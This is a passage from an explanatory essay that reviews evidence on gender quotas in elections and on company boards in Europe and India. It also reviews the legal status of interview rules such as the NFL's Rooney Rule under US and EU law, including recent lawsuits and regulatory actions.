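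Election quotas offer better evidence about quality, because researchers can compare many local councils. In 1993 Sweden's Social Democrats began to require local parties to alternate men and women on their lists. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) measured politicians' competence by comparing their earnings in their ordinary jobs with those of similar people. Where the quota raised women's representation most, the competence of male politicians rose, and that of female politicians did not noticeably change. The researchers attribute much of the rise to the departure of mediocre male leaders, who had an interest in surrounding themselves with other mediocre men.

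In *Gender Quotas and the Quality of Politicians*, Baltrunaite, Bello and colleagues (2014) found that a short-lived Italian quota in the 1990s raised the average education of local councillors, as more educated women and fewer poorly educated men were elected. In Spain, by contrast, a quota brought more women onto councils without changing councillors' education or the votes their lists received. Bagues and Campa (2021) found this in *Can Gender Quotas in Candidate Lists Empower Women?* by comparing towns just above and just below the population at which the quota applied. After three elections, the quota had not helped women to become mayors or party leaders.

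None of these measures is a true score, since a well-paid or well-educated person may still govern badly. But none of the three studies found the fall in quality that critics of quotas predict, and two found a rise.

India provides evidence on what happens after a quota ends. Mumbai reserves randomly chosen council seats for women for one election at a time. Bhavnani (2009), in *Do Electoral Quotas Work after They Are Withdrawn?*, found that a woman was about five times as likely to win a seat if it had been reserved at the previous election. Some of that advantage may come from already holding the seat. In Indian villages, however, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) found in *Powerful Women* that having had a female leader improved voters' opinion of how effective women are as leaders, which is the kind of learning the models assume.

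### Company boards

Norway required listed companies to give women at least 40% of board seats by 2008, up from about 9% in 2003. Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, found that share prices fell when the government announced the law and that companies' market value declined over the following years. The new boards were younger and less experienced. A minimum so far above women's share of experienced executives could well reserve too many places, at least in the short run.

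Later work casts doubt on the size of the damage. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) re-examined the share prices and found no significant effect. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand, Black and colleagues, 2019) found that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than the women who had served before it, but found little sign that the quota helped women lower down in the same companies. *Do Board Gender Quotas Matter?* (Ferrari, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) found that an Italian quota raised board members' education but had no significant effect on company performance.

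### The law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from basing decisions on race or sex, and it generally rules out fixed hiring quotas. But in 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans that addressed a clear imbalance, were temporary and left opportunities open to everyone else. Supporters of interview rules have argued that such rules are legally safer than these plans because they don't require employers to hire the people they interview.

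That argument has become harder to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. The decision did not concern employers, but it encouraged challenges to their policies. Fare's *Equal opportunity in US sport* summarises a 2025 law article by N. Jeremi Duru on whether the Rooney Rule can survive the decision. In June 2025, the Court held that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in March 2025 that the law covers placing people on a candidate slate or excluding them from it. The EEOC's statement and the Attorney General's guidance of July 2025 leave little doubt about the administration's position, though courts may disagree with it.

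Some challenges have targeted the NFL directly. America First Legal, a conservative group, filed a complaint with the EEOC about the Rooney Rule in 2024. It filed another in December 2025 about the San Francisco 49ers' diversity programmes (Stearns, 2025, *Stephen Miller-Backed Group Files Federal Complaint Against NFL 49ers Over DEI*). Florida sent the league a warning letter and a subpoena in 2026.

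Florida's settlement with another company suggests what the state may want. In September 2026, Starbucks agreed to pay $1 million and to stop using goals, quotas and preferences based on race or sex throughout the company, according to *Starbucks resolves Florida DEI lawsuit with blockbuster agreement* (Price and Taylor, 2026). The settlement doesn't bind other employers, but it shows that one state can change a company's practices everywhere without a court ruling on whether those practices were lawful.

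Brian Flores's lawsuit instead alleges that the NFL discriminates against Black coaches despite the rule. Harris (2026), in *Will Brian Flores' suit pull back the curtains on NFL hiring practices?*, describes his aim as truth and transparency in the hiring of head coaches. Three teams have appealed a judge's refusal to send their part of the case to the league's own arbitration (Law360, *Teams In Flores' Bias Suit Take Arbitration Denial To 2nd Circ*). At the end of November 2026, the league was also resisting the release of notes from a 2018 diversity event (Kaplan, 2026, *NFL, Brian Flores Fight Over Sealed League Diversity Documents*). Even if Flores wins, the case may not settle whether a required interview is lawful.

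To defend a minimum in court as a correction for bias, an employer would need evidence that its own evaluations are biased, and rejected candidates could use the same evidence to sue.

### The law in the European Union

EU law gives employers more freedom, at least for measures based on sex. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court of Justice accepted a German rule, very similar to a Rooney Rule, that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in public-sector jobs where they were under-represented. The Court reasoned that the rule offered women a better chance without deciding the outcome.

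The Court is stricter about the final choice. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man, provided it still considers each candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that favoured candidates from the under-represented sex even if they were less qualified.

A 2022 directive takes the same approach to company boards. By June 30, 2026, large listed companies were to have at least 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex. Companies that fall short must select candidates by clear and neutral criteria, and must normally prefer the candidate of the under-represented sex when two are equally qualified. The directive is a temporary measure of the kind Komiyama and Noda favour, though it expires on a fixed date, at the end of 2038.

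A preference that applies only when candidates have equal scores does little to correct for bias in those scores. In the six-candidate example, group B's best candidate scores lower than every candidate from group A, so the preference never applies.
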